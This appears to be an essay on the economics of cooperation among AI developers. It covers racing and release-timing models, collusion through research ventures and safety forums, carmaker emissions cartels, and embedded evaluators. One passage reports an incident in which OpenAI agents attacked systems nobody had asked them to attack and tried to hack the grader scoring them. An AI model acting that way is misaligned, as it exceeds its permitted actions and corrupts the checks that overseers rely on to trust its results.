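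Developers that aren't ready thus have a reason to bluff, as Khrushchev did. Tests by an independent evaluator would be more convincing than an announcement, but they would also expose the developers that are behind.

Delay is harder to sustain if being first has lasting benefits. If the first developer kept earning 9 a month instead of 8 after its rival caught up, it would wait only if k were at most three months, rather than five. If it kept earning 10 or more, it would release however fast the rival could respond.

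Shared danger has the opposite effect. Suppose that after the first release there is a 1% chance each month of an accident that ends both developers' profits. The longest k then rises from five months to ten. Credible news of danger can therefore help developers hold back, unless the news also convinces one of them that it is losing the race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a similar result for research. Two firms can each slow down or speed up at any time, but a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag, until its developer deploys it. Whatever the lag, the firms race if the risk of disaster is low and can keep to a safe pace if it is high enough. At intermediate risk, they can keep to a safe pace only if the lag is short, because a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later. The paper suggests that firms could benefit from letting an outside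 evaluator track their unreleased models.

### When faster news makes stopping harder

Faster news about a rival doesn't always help, at least when stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls further behind and is still exposed to the danger from its rival's research. In one numerical example, if the news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, both firms can end up racing for ever because each expects the other to.

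They then add the possibility that a rival would never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The technology in the example is so dangerous that even this chance can be enough for both to stop together when news that a firm has stopped takes three periods to reach its rival. If it takes one period, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival would follow almost at once.

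A small increase in transparency could therefore make matters worse between developers that barely trust each other. This depends on developers being unable to restart once they stop. They can usually resume after a pause, so the finding applies better to abandoning a line of research than to delaying a launch.

### Capability, danger and plans

News about capability would probably show today's leading AI developers that they are in a close race more often than a hopeless one, since the lead has mostly changed through small improvements. News of a close race leads developers to test less in the racing models, but helps them delay release in the game where their AI models are already finished. Both effects could occur at once, since two developers that learned they were level might hold back their finished models while hurrying to train the next ones.

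News of a large gap lets the leader take more time, but its effect on the developer behind is less predictable. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the laggard isn't very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. A small AI company that learned it was two years behind might likewise turn to cheaper models instead of cutting its safety tests.

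The effect of news about a developer's plans depends on how the developer words them. Suppose one of the two developers with finished models announces that it will release in six months. The other's profits are worth 171 if it releases on the same day, but 175 if it releases a month earlier. The developer that made the announcement can work this out too, so it has a reason to release earlier still, and the date keeps moving earlier until both release immediately and earn 160 each.

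If a developer instead said it would wait as long as its rival did, the rival would have no date to beat. If the rival believed this and could match a release within five months, both would do better to wait. But such a statement is close to an offer to collude, whether the developers use the delay to run safety tests or just to keep selling their old models.

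## Can cooperation on safety be kept apart from cooperation on price?

Felstead and other supporters of safety sharing expect AI developers to cooperate on safety and keep competing in other ways. But cooperation on safety may be hard to keep apart from cooperation on price. Developers could threaten to end their safety cooperation with any rival that cuts its prices, or use safety meetings to talk about prices. Even colluding on price alone would probably change how they compete on everything else.

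### Retaliating somewhere else

Firms that compete in several markets can respond to cheating in one by retaliating in all of them. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when this helps firms collude. If the firms and the markets are all alike, the wider retaliation makes no difference, because a firm that expects it will cheat everywhere, and its gain and its loss grow in proportion. But if collusion is easy in one market and hard in another, firms can use the threat of retaliation in the easy market to sustain collusion in the hard one.

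Suppose four developers sell both at published prices and through private contracts. A monopolist would earn 100 a month in each market, and the monthly discount factor δ is 0.98. Rivals notice a cut in a published price after one month and a secret contract discount after 18 months.

On its own, the contract market is too hard to police. A developer that keeps to the high price earns 25 a month, worth 1,250 in total, while one that offers secret discounts earns 100 a month for 18 months, worth about 1,520. But if the others would respond to secret discounts by ending collusion on published prices too, collusion holds in both markets. Keeping to both high prices is worth 2,500, while the best way to cheat, giving secret discounts for 18 months and cutting the published price only in the last month, is worth about 1,960.

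Safety cooperation could serve the same purpose. If each developer valued the others' safety findings at 8 a month or more, the threat of losing them would be enough to stop secret discounts on contracts, even if published prices were fully competitive.

A developer's threat to stop warning a rival about dangerous flaws if the rival cuts its prices may not be believable. Carrying it out would raise the risk of an accident that hurt the whole industry, and the developer would lose the rival's warnings in return. Linking the two kinds of cooperation would also be bad for safety, because a false alarm like those in Green and Porter's model would then end the safety cooperation as well as start a price war.

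The best evidence on contact across markets comes from American airlines, which compete with each other on many routes. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* estimates that airlines with few routes in common didn't cooperate on fares, while those with many coordinated almost perfectly. Sharing more routes made a difference only for airlines that shared few or a moderate number already. AI developers already compete in chatbots, coding tools and sales to businesses, so a safety forum might add little to their ability to threaten each other with retaliation. But competing on the same route is different from working together. The study also infers cooperation from fares and a model of demand, so a different model might give a different answer.

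### What else people discuss

Meetings are a more obvious problem. In the laboratory, groups of four students charged far more when they could talk to each other. Developers that already meet to discuss safety can more easily start a conversation about price.

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) describes several cases where companies that did research together also fixed prices. Samsung, Infineon, Hynix and Elpida, whose executives had discussed prices at joint meetings, pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. A fifth company, Micron, avoided a fine by applying for amnesty. The companies had belonged to various research ventures, including Sematech, a consortium of chip makers. In another case, the US Department of Justice said disc drive makers had discussed prices at meetings of their trade organisation.

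These cases show that research partners sometimes fix prices, but not that the research led to it. Large chip makers join many ventures, so almost any cartel among them would include research partners.

Working together can also affect collusion even if firms never discuss prices. Sovinsky cites theoretical work in which firms use a joint venture to show each other that they are willing to cooperate. In another model, sharing research makes firms' costs more alike, which makes it easier for them to agree on a price. But firms that develop a product together may sell closer substitutes, which gives each more to gain by undercutting the others. Sharing safety methods could make AI developers' costs and products slightly more alike, since these methods affect what a model costs to run and how it behaves.

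### Joint research as a cover for collusion

The United States has tried something like the legal protection that supporters of safety sharing want. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 lets companies register a joint research venture with the authorities. If somebody later sues over the venture, the court has to weigh its benefits against its harms, and the members pay only the actual damages instead of triple. Economists have used the register to look for signs of collusion.

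*Collusion Through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) examines the market shares of firms in joint research ventures. When three of the four Cournot firms in the earlier example colluded, their combined share fell from 75% to 50%. If the three had used joint research to cut their costs, they would have sold more and gained share. A fall in the members' combined share is therefore a sign that collusion outweighs any cost savings.

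In a 2010 working paper, Duso and colleagues applied this test to the 785 ventures that companies registered between 1985 and 1999. They could match about 1,000 participating companies to financial records, and they compared those companies with others in the same industries that had joined no venture. Many companies belonged to several ventures, so they also counted how many competitors each company met across all its ventures.

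| Type of participation | Change in market share over three years | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 points | No |
| Only ventures without competitors | +3.4 points | Yes |
| At least one venture with a competitor | −0.2 points | No |
| Few competitors met | +0.4 points | No |
| A medium number met | −0.9 points | Weakly |
| Many met | −2.8 points | Yes |

The average venture between competitors therefore looks harmless. The losses appear when a company's ventures connect it to a large part of its industry. Duso and colleagues put the threshold at about 18% of the company's direct competitors, and 198 of the 678 companies that joined ventures with competitors exceeded it at some point.

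Large ventures might lose market share simply because they are hard to manage. Duso and colleagues tested this by looking at large networks of companies that didn't compete, and found that their members gained share. This is evidence against that explanation, but rivals may be less willing than other partners to contribute their best work, so a large group of rivals could still be unusually inefficient. The industry categories were also broad. The typical one contained 34 firms, many of which probably didn't compete with each other.

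The 18% figure is hard to apply to AI. A frontier developer with three close rivals exceeds it by working with only one of them. If all four colluded, their shares might not change, so the test could miss a cartel that included every close rival.

Sovinsky used a change in the law instead. In 1993 the Department of Justice made it easier for a cartel member to escape punishment by confessing first, and in 1994 it extended the policy to individuals who came forward on their own. Applications for amnesty rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The changes made collusion riskier without making research any less useful. If companies then became less willing to join research ventures, collusion had probably been part of the attraction.

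Sovinsky used records from 1986 to 2001 to estimate that, after the rules changed, the chance of joining a venture fell by an average of 41% among computer and chip makers, 34% among telecoms companies and 33% among oil refiners. In most of these markets, the fall was larger for ventures whose members had a larger share of the market. The effect almost disappeared when Sovinsky repeated the analysis with a different year for the rule change.

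These large percentage drops reflect small absolute changes. In the broadest computer category, a company's chance of joining any particular venture in a given year was about 1.1%, and it fell by about 0.3 percentage points. Sovinsky chose the three industries partly because they had a history of antitrust cases. Across all industries together, the chance fell by only 1.5% to 4%.

The estimates also changed between versions. The study began as a paper by Goeree and Helland (Sovinsky then published as Goeree), and a later version by Sovinsky and Helland put the drop for computer and chip makers at 33% instead of 41%.

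A larger problem is that much else changed in the mid-1990s, including the internet boom and the regulation of American telecoms, and Sovinsky warns that the estimates may include the effects of such changes. Companies might also have avoided ventures for innocent reasons. Once any member of a group could escape punishment by reporting the others, a cautious lawyer might have advised against meeting rivals at all.

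Neither study measured prices, but together they suggest that some companies used research ventures to collude, mostly when the ventures included a large part of an industry. A safety forum for frontier developers would also include a large part of its industry, although its members would have a public reason to meet that most research ventures lack.

### Colluding on price and competing on the rest

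Firms that stop competing on price may compete harder in other ways. Economists call this semicollusion, and *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) points out that it can leave the firms worse off than if they hadn't colluded.

The four firms in the earlier example have costs of 20 a unit. When they compete, the price is 40 and each earns 400. Suppose that half of the cost is for capacity, such as data centres, which they have to build before they can sell anything, and that they collude on price and divide sales in proportion to capacity. Once the capacity is built, their best joint price is 65, which gives them 3,025 to share before subtracting the cost of capacity. Each firm builds more to claim a larger share, so together they build enough for 227 units but sell only 55. Each ends up with a profit of 189, less than half of what it earned by competing, and buyers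 pay 65 instead of 40.

Firms that foresaw this would either not agree on prices or try to extend the agreement to capacity. They can't rely on competition over capacity to end the price agreement. In *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, Fershtman and Muller (1986) found conditions under which a price agreement remains stable while its members compete over capacity.

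A safety forum that gradually began fixing prices could therefore speed up the race it was meant to slow, just as firms that colluded on output in Schinkel and Spiegel's model invested more than competing firms did.

An agreement that covered only the pace of development could lower prices for buyers, because developers that couldn't offer a better model than their rivals might have to offer a cheaper one. But lower profits would also give developers a stronger reason to collude on price, and their meetings about the pace of development would give them an opportunity to do it.

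### Smog

Companies can also collude on the improvements they are supposed to be making. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices to reduce smog. The carmakers had worked on these devices together since the 1950s, and in 1955 they agreed to let one another use their patents for free. The agreement spread useful inventions, but it also meant that no carmaker could get far ahead by inventing something first.

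The government alleged that the carmakers had also agreed to fit new devices only on dates that suited all of them, and not to compete for publicity about their progress. For example, it said they could have fitted all 1962 models with a device that captures engine fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963 outside California. They also told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by other companies, and the carmakers soon found that they could fit controls to the 1966 models.

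They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement banned them from agreeing to delay the devices and from exchanging confidential information about developing or installing the devices. They could still share basic research and anything they had published.

As long as the carmakers all gave California the same date for exhaust controls, the state had little reason to think an earlier one was possible. Rivals therefore have a reason to discourage each other from doing better than the rules require, because one company's success can lead the government to demand the same from all of them.

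### Cleaner than the law requires

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. They worked together on a system that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. This cooperation was legal at first, and Margrethe Vestager, then Europe's competition commissioner, said it had brought the technology to market quickly, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

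Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* explains that drivers dislike refilling. A carmaker could therefore compete by making cars that clean their exhaust better, go further between refills, or do both with a larger tank.

Between 2009 and 2014 Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler coordinated the sizes of their tanks for AdBlue, a fluid used to clean diesel exhaust, and the distance between refills. They also told each other how much AdBlue they expected an average car to use. Each could then be fairly sure that the others wouldn't clean exhaust much better than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According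 to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*, this was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development.

The decision doesn't show how much dirtier the air became. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission didn't have to prove that the companies had carried out their agreement. Rebstock's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* gives BMW's side. BMW admitted to "excessive transparency" but said that the talks had no influence on its cars, and that it had fitted much larger tanks than the group had discussed. If so, the agreement didn't hold BMW back, though it may have held back the others. The Commission also dropped its more serious charges against BMW, including one about software that limited the use of AdBlue.

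A letter from the European Commission's competition department in *Case AT.40178* (2021) may be the most useful document for AI developers. It lists eight kinds of cooperation among the carmakers that the department saw no reason to investigate further. Five of them have fairly close counterparts in AI.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone | A possible counterpart in AI |
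|---|---|---|
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | A minimum set of danger tests |
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each set it up separately for its own cars | Shared testing software |
| Focused joint work on one cleaning technology | Each could develop and sell others | Joint work on one way of monitoring models |
| Planned a network of places to refill | They shared demand data only as anonymous totals | Pooled figures on attacks |
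| Agreed a common position on future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | Joint proposals for AI regulation |

The other three were a standard filler neck, quality standards for AdBlue, and warnings to refill. The department didn't think customers chose a car for its refill warnings, so a common design did them little harm. That reasoning wouldn't cover everything AI developers might want to standardise. For example, customers probably do care how often a model refuses harmless requests.

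### When a minimum becomes a maximum

A shared safety standard is meant to set a minimum, but it can also become a maximum. Suppose each of four developers could add a safeguard that costs 10 a month. A developer gains customers worth 16 a month if it is the only one to add the safeguard, and loses as much if it is the only one without it. If they compete, all four add it. The public is safer, but no developer gains customers, and each is 10 a month worse off than if all four had agreed to leave it out.

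The developers would therefore all prefer a standard that left out the safeguard, as long as none of them added it anyway. A developer that added it would gain 6 a month until the others copied it, then lose 10 a month. With δ at 0.98, none of them would add it if the others could copy it within four years. Knowing that their rivals would follow would be enough to deter them, without any threats.

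The same standard could do no harm if customers cared less about the safeguard. Suppose the only developer to add it won customers worth just 2 a month. Nobody would add it voluntarily, so a standard that left it out would change nothing, and the public would be safer if the standard included it.

Whether a standard is a floor or a ceiling depends less on its wording than on whether each developer remains free to do more than it requires, do it sooner, and advertise it. The German carmakers restricted how much more each would do, and the American carmakers allegedly restricted when they would act and what they would say about it.

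Advertising matters because a safeguard can attract customers only if they know about it. In the example, a ban on advertising would remove the gain of 16 and with it the reason to add the safeguard. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority dealt with a restriction of this kind in *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), where carmakers had agreed not to compete in advertising how much of their cars could be recycled.

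There are reasonable exceptions. A developer that finds a jailbreak affecting every company's models should probably keep quiet until the others have fixed it. But it can fix its own model at once and say so publicly after a short, fixed delay. An agreement never to compare models' safety in public would be much harder to justify.

Allowing developers to exceed a safety standard isn't enough to preserve competition if they tell each other that they don't plan to. A standard could say that everyone may test for longer than two months, but if all four developers privately confirm that they will test for exactly two, none has to worry that a rival will advertise a more careful process. Developers can share a testing method without disclosing how far beyond the minimum they intend to go.

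An outsider could check whether any developer exceeds the standard. If every developer does exactly the minimum, the standard may be acting as a ceiling, or customers may be unwilling to pay for more. It would be more suspicious if developers had done more before the standard existed and then cut back to it.

The test works less well for a pause, which deliberately limits capability. A pause can leave developers free to do more safety work, but it stops them from releasing better models sooner. It has to be justified by the harm it prevents. Passing the test on safety work would show only that the pause doesn't restrict more than it needs to.

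The test also doesn't protect price competition. Developers could write a good minimum standard, exceed it, advertise that they had, and still discuss contract prices informally when they meet. To prevent that, they could send safety engineers to meetings instead of sales staff, and share their findings through an outside evaluator so that they need to meet less often.

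## What each kind of AI disclosure would let rivals do

Sending only engineers to safety meetings does little to prevent collusion if the safety findings themselves contain the information rivals would need to collude. Rivals can use information to settle on terms, such as a price or an earliest release date, and to detect a firm that breaks those terms. It is less useful for punishing that firm. Rivals can also use information to match a competitor's product or to prevent harm.

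Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, distinguishes sharing that reduces technical uncertainty from sharing that reduces strategic uncertainty. For example, whether a safeguard works is a technical uncertainty, and when a rival will launch is a strategic one. Sharing the results of danger tests on an unreleased model can reduce both.

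The table rates how useful each kind of information would be if developers promptly shared detailed, company-level versions of it with each other. The ratings are rough judgements based on economic theory and other industries, because nobody has measured these effects in AI.

| Information | Settling on terms | Detecting cheating | Matching a product | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and safety techniques | Low | Low | Some | High |
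| Incident and vulnerability reports | Low | Low | Some | High |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Some | Some | Some | High |
| Scores of released models | Low | Low | Low | Some |
| Capability levels of unreleased models | High | High | Some | Some |
| Computing plans and training dates | High | High | Some | Low |
| Release dates | High | Low | Some | Low |
| Safety thresholds that trigger a delay | High | Some | Low | Some |
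| Cost of safeguards | Some | Some | Low | Low |

### Methods, incidents and attacks

A developer that shares a test for deception shows rivals how to look for it without revealing how capable its own model is. But some safety techniques also make a model more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably, so sharing them helps rivals match the developer's product.

In the 2025 exercise that Felstead describes, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models. Each could already buy access to those models, so each probably learned little about the other's capability that it couldn't have found out alone. The main benefit was that each company's models went through a second set of tests. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 60% of the serious flaws in its model. If a rival's tests catch 60% of the rest, the two sets together catch 84%. If the rival looks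 for much the same things and catches only 20% of the rest, they catch 68%.

When a rival tests a released model, it finds flaws only after customers have the model. Testing before release would prevent more harm, but the rival would learn how good the next model is. Developers could avoid this by swapping tests instead of models, with each running the other's tests on its own unreleased model and keeping the scores private. However, a developer that has the tests can train its model to pass them, and nobody outside would know if it ignored a bad result.

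Incident reports reveal a little more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that judged their performance. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if this had happened to it. To do that, the others need to know how OpenAI had set up the agents and what its monitoring missed, but not when OpenAI will launch its next model. Any honest report would also show that the agents were capable of the attack.

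Leaving out the developer's name wouldn't hide much. If one of four developers reports an incident anonymously, each of the others knows it came from one of three companies, and the date or the type of model may show which one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about outsiders' attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and the companies want to detect it when it breaks their terms of service. Sharing suspicious request patterns does not reveal prices or launch dates, but a careless exchange could identify a developer's large customers.

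The exchange could still affect prices by weakening outside competition. In the earlier example, customers could get an open-weight model for 10 and thought a frontier model was worth 30 more, so a cartel couldn't charge them more than 40. If less copying widened that gap to 45, the limit would rise to 55. The price under Cournot competition would stay at 40, so frontier customers would lose only if the developers also colluded. People who rely on open-weight models would have worse ones whether or not the developers colluded. In the developers' favour, a company that can't prevent copying has less reason to pay for expensive training.

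### Project Glasswing and the companies outside it

Sharing can also harm the companies that are left out. Anthropic didn't release Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to give more than 40 companies access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important systems. The members, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, also share sensitive information and best practices.

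Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that this gives large companies a head start. Google can use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors wait, and CrowdStrike is a member while smaller cybersecurity firms aren't. If Anthropic later releases the model to everyone, attackers could use it against the products of companies that haven't had time to prepare. Singh also worries that practices agreed inside the group could become industry standards that keep newcomers out.

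This problem differs from collusion because it could raise prices even if members competed fiercely with each other. It is probably smaller for shared software than for a company's own products. When a member fixes an operating system that everyone uses, its competitors' computers become safer too, but a small browser company gets no help with its own code. Admitting more companies would reduce the unfairness but increase the risk that an attacker gets hold of the model. Singh suggests asking the US Department of Justice to review how long the exclusive access lasts and what members may use it for. A short period of exclusive access would limit the head start without giving the model to everyone at once.

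Glasswing also gave Google, a rival frontier developer, a close look at Anthropic's unreleased model. OpenAI and Meta weren't members. Google probably learned more about Anthropic's progress from weeks of using the model than it would have from a published score.

### Scores and danger tests

Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves, so publishing its scores mainly helps customers, who can compare models without running their own tests. This probably strengthens competition. When developers launch a model, they often publish a system card, a document describing how they tested it. By then the results are much less useful to a rival than they would have been a few months earlier.

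The same scores are far more sensitive before release. Developers that know how capable each other's next models are can more easily find a release date that suits all of them, and can check whether anyone has broken an agreement to slow down. A rival may also learn from a score that a capability is possible, though not how to build the model.

Reporting only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold reveals less about its capability than reporting its exact score, but how much it reveals depends on the result. Suppose rivals think an unreleased model could score anywhere from 40 to 80 on a test of hacking ability, with every score equally likely, and the danger threshold is 75. Learning that the model is below the threshold narrows the range only to between 40 and 75, while learning that it is above narrows the range to between 75 and 80. A report that a model has crossed the threshold,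 which other developers most need to hear, therefore also reveals the most about its capability.

In the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing, the auditor might report a single failure without naming the developer. The developer that failed would learn that it alone has crossed the threshold, while the others would learn that a rival is ahead of them on that capability. The others would also have to pause, which limits how they can use this information during the pause.

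### Plans, thresholds and costs

Computing plans resemble the airlines' public talk about capacity. They show roughly how much a developer will be able to sell and how large a model it can train, and training dates help rivals guess when the model will launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company can't publish. Disclosing these facts does little to prevent harm in ordinary times, because a developer with a large data centre may be careful or careless. Disclosure matters much more during a pause, when each developer would want evidence that the others had stopped training.

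Customers can plan around a publicly announced launch date, but a date shared privately is useful only to rivals, who can use it to agree on when to launch or to launch just before the other developer. Sharing the date does little to help them detect cheating, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale.

Disclosures about safety thresholds are harder to judge. Suppose a developer promises to wait three months before releasing any model that crosses a danger threshold. Rivals that learn a model has crossed it know they have three months without competition from that model, and they could use the time to test their own models for longer or to rush them out. If all four developers adopted the same rule, it would amount to terms for delaying releases, and each could tell when another should be waiting.

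But outsiders can't hold a developer to a secret threshold, and even when a threshold is published, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A pact that relied on thresholds this vague would be hard to police, because a developer could break it while believing that it hadn't.

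Colluding rivals could use even seemingly harmless disclosures of safeguard costs to tell whether a price cut reflects lower costs or cheating, because safeguards are part of the cost of running a model. Cost figures could also help developers keep a safety standard low by showing which of them is most likely to exceed it.

Firms that compete on price normally lose by revealing their own costs, so a regular exchange of cost figures would need some explanation. An innocent one could be that a firm wants to persuade the others that a safeguard is cheap enough to adopt. But its engineers could do that by sharing the method and how much extra computing it needs per request, without disclosing what the company pays for computing or how much of the cost it plans to pass on to customers.

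### What delay, totals and publication do

Delay makes information less useful to rivals, but the delay needed varies widely by type of information. Test results lose much of their sensitivity on the day the model goes on sale, while sales figures stay useful to a cartel for longer. In the earlier Bertrand example, four firms could collude even if cheating went unnoticed for 14 months, or five months with the lower discount factor. Sales figures published three months late would therefore still be early enough to police secret discounts. The three-month delay in the old US safe harbour, which ITIF wants to restore, is probably too short to prevent this.

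Combining figures into a total is meant to hide what each company contributed. With only four companies it hides little. Suppose four developers report how many thousand AI chips they will be running next spring:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Developer D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (thousands) | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 1,400 |

A sees only the total of 1,400, but it knows that its own figure is 500, so the other three will have 900 between them. If B has told its investors that it will have 400, A knows that C and D will have the other 500. If A can also estimate C's figure from the size of C's data centres, it can estimate D's too.

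Publishing the total repeatedly reveals more. If the next total is 1,550 and everyone knows that only D has opened a new site, D must have added about 150. Publishing an average reveals just as much, since anyone can multiply it by four to get the total. Publishing only the highest of four test scores still lets the developer with that score learn that it is ahead, and the other three learn exactly how far behind they are.

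A total of four can also expose cheating even when it doesn't reveal the cheat. Suppose developers have agreed how many chips to buy, and each one's purchases normally differ from the plan by about 10,000 for innocent reasons. One of them secretly buys an extra 30,000. With four developers, normal variation in the other three's combined purchases is about 17,000, so the extra chips stand out by 1.7 times the usual variation. With 20 developers, the variation in the others' total is about 44,000, and the same purchase is only 0.7 times as large. (This assumes that the innocent differences are unrelated. If a chip shortage hit all the developers at once, cheating would be harder to see in either case.)

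Adding a small fifth company wouldn't solve the problem. If it had 10,000 chips, the total would be 1,410,000, and A could ignore it and still be almost right about the rest. The old safe harbour also required that no participant be able to work out another's data. Sales statistics would break its 25% limit too, however many small companies took part, because Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each receive more than 25% of business spending.

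Publication adds readers who may put pressure on the developer, such as customers and regulators, but unlike delay and aggregation, it hides nothing from rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from hiring. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible.

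### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a developer and see much of what its own staff see. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The arrangement is meant to let evaluators use a developer's private information to check whether it is being careful, without revealing that information to rivals.

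Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators need to see unreleased models. Developers used to bring them in shortly before launch, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. These risks can also depend on how well the company monitors the model. To catch them, evaluators need the information that would be most useful to a competitor.

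METR's work at Anthropic is the clearest example so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

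Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing and roughly what it contained, but they can't check the reasoning.

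The redactions probably kept useful details from rivals, but they couldn't remove the main conclusion, which reveals something about Anthropic's progress. A competitor might respond by using more AI in its own research. An evaluator could avoid this by publishing no conclusion, but then the public would learn nothing.

A British parliamentary committee asked to see the full report. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, then asked for a confidential copy and said that the refusal reinforced concerns about developers putting competition before public safety. The economic case for withholding the report from the committee is weaker than the case for withholding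 it from the public, since a committee that keeps it confidential doesn't help any rival. The remaining risk is a leak, which becomes more likely with every additional reader.

Developers' own reports can also leave out evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted reviewed, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. This included an internal survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, which the published report only summarised.

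Evaluators can also miss problems when a developer limits what they see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with rules on what they may access. Apollo obtained the right to explain these limits publicly, because otherwise a report that found no problems might reassure people about things the evaluators never saw.

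The arrangement could also bring rivals' secrets together within a single assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR among its four assessors, so METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR has also worked on risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR (2026) reports that attackers probed the group's systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a successful attack could expose several developers' secrets at once.

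Evaluators could pass on information without meaning to. Someone who has seen a clever technique at one company may find it hard not to ask about it at the next. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, and provide for a secure environment on its site. Using separate teams for each developer would reduce the risk further, but it would cost more and make comparisons harder. Government testers face the same problem, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models before their release, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

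Even a perfectly discreet evaluator can help rivals collude, as the intermediaries who collected sales figures for cartels did. If four developers agreed to train more slowly, evaluators who quickly reported breaches could sustain a pact that would otherwise fail, just as shared sales figures can sustain a price agreement. This holds whether the developers want more time for safety work or just want to spend less on competing.

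Evaluators would find a limit on computing power much easier to police than a limit on the rate of progress. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR still wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate of progress was 1.3 or 3 times the historical rate. That range is too wide to show whether a developer had kept a promise to slow its progress by a third. But a limit on computing power is also closer to an ordinary cartel's limit on capacity.

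Evaluators could avoid policing output by certifying only that a developer had finished its promised safety work before going further. If computing or training has to be limited, an evaluator that reports breaches to a regulator with the power to impose fines doesn't need to tell rivals anything. Under a voluntary pact, the evaluator has to tell rivals about a breach because they are the ones who must respond to it.

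## What the 2026 calls to slow AI development show

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly discussed slowing AI development together. Rivals rarely talk so openly about how fast to compete. Within a week, four of the companies' customers had sued them over the discussions.

### A proposal and three replies

In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They were describing the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues had described in 2019.

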